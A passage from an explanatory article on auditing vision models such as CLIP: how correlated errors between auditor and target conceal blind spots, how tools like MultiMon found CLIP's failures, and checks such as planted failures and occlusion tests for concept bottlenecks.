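|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 12 | 60% |
| 1 (same encoder, used the same way) | 0 | 20 | 100% |

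The audit also makes the target look better as the correlation rises. The developer would count 16, 8 or no blind spots, although there are always 20.

An auditor's independence from the target can matter more than its accuracy. An auditor that misses only 10% of distinctions, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the target's, overlooks 40% of the target's blind spots. An independent auditor with a 20% error rate overlooks half as many, or 20%. Adding a second auditor with the same error rate, independent of both the target and the first independent auditor, would reduce that share to 4%.

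Real models are unlikely to be independent. Choi and colleagues found correlations of 0.23 to 0.68 between medical-image networks with unrelated encoders. If an auditor's misses were equally correlated with the target's, the auditor would miss 38% to 74% of the target's blind spots. This range is only a rough guide because the correlations come from a different task.

The last row of the table also needs a qualification, because two systems with the same encoder miss exactly the same distinctions only if they use its output in the same way. LLaVA-1.5's success with left and right suggests that an auditor given CLIP's patch tokens could find some of CLIP's access failures.

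### The tools that found CLIP's failures

The same problem affects what researchers know about CLIP itself. MultiMon uses DistilRoBERTa as its reference model, and the search for CLIP-blind pairs uses DINOv2, so neither method finds a difference that CLIP and the reference model both miss.

DistilRoBERTa is a small relative of BERT, a text model that earlier researchers found weak on negation and large numbers, according to *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*. Yet the search that used DistilRoBERTa as its reference model found negation to be CLIP's most consistent failure. The reference model doesn't have to be right every time. If a collection has 10,000 pairs that differ only in a "not", and DistilRoBERTa separates 1% of them, 100 pairs remain, which may be enough to reveal the pattern. The search misses only differences that the reference model almost never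 detects.

A language model then has to identify patterns among the pairs. GPT-4 found 14, Claude 11 and GPT-3.5 8. For the patterns that all three found, new pairs written from Claude's descriptions succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 80.2% for GPT-4's and 69.5% for GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 found the most patterns but Claude's descriptions worked best, which is a reason to use several models.

Some mistakes by these helper models do more harm than others. If GPT-4 invents a pattern, the new pairs it writes for that pattern will usually fail the direct test on CLIP. If DistilRoBERTa wrongly treats two synonyms as different, a person can see the mistake by reading the captions. But the process has no way to reveal a pattern that was never listed. The reported failures are therefore fairly reliable, but CLIP may still handle some unlisted differences badly.

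Tests with known changes, such as the photographs in What's Up, don't need a reference model because the researchers moved the objects themselves. However, they cover only differences that someone thought of in advance. Combining these tests with searches that use a reference model gives better coverage than relying on either method alone.

### Checks that make the practice defensible

The most useful check is to try the explainer on cases where the answer is known. Last-layer neurons provide such cases for labels, and drawn shapes provide them for concepts. To test a search tool, developers can plant failures. Suppose they collect 100 kinds of difference that the target is known to miss, and the tool finds 40 of them. If the tool then finds 20 blind spots in ordinary data, the true number is probably about 50. This estimate assumes that natural blind spots are as easy to find as planted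 ones, and it will be too low if they are harder to find. Veikherman and colleagues used a related idea to bound the effect of an imperfect probe.

A label also needs testing on new images, including some that don't fit it, because a neuron that activates for everything would pass a test that used only matching images. Real photos with human judgements are the safest choice when the label involves something that image generators draw badly. The crowd-sourced study reduced the estimated cost of judging 1,000 neuron labels from $108,000 to $720, mainly by choosing the most informative images. It used SigLIP to choose them, so the estimates may be less precise for concepts that SigLIP misses, even though the researchers corrected for this statistically.

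For concept bottlenecks, developers should also test whether each score depends on the right part of the image. Yan and colleagues cover up the named part, then cover up a different part of similar size. If a "shade" score comes from the lampshade, covering the shade should lower it much more than covering the other part. They train their model to produce this larger drop, using images in which people have outlined the parts. On six datasets, the model beat the best of twelve other methods by 8.6 to 42.2 points on a measure of whether concepts respond to the right place. It still beat all twelve when only 5% of the training images had outlines and concept labels.

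That model still uses CLIP's image encoder, so outlines can redirect what the encoder detects but can't restore a detail it has lost. Developers can avoid the shared encoder. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) turns more than 40 existing classifiers into concept bottlenecks without CLIP or labelled concepts, and reports higher accuracy than CLIP-based versions. Higher accuracy doesn't show that the concepts mean what their names suggest, so these models need the same tests.

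Repeating an explanation is a weaker check. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) runs CLIP-Dissect on 100 resampled sets of images to measure how much a neuron's label depends on the images used. This can expose a label chosen by chance, but not a consistent error, because CLIP would make the same mistake in every run.

All these checks measure how accurate explanations are on average. If a hospital uses a concept bottleneck to justify one patient's diagnosis, a good average doesn't show that the concepts were right for that patient. Rudin's objection still applies in that case, unless a doctor can check the concepts against the image.
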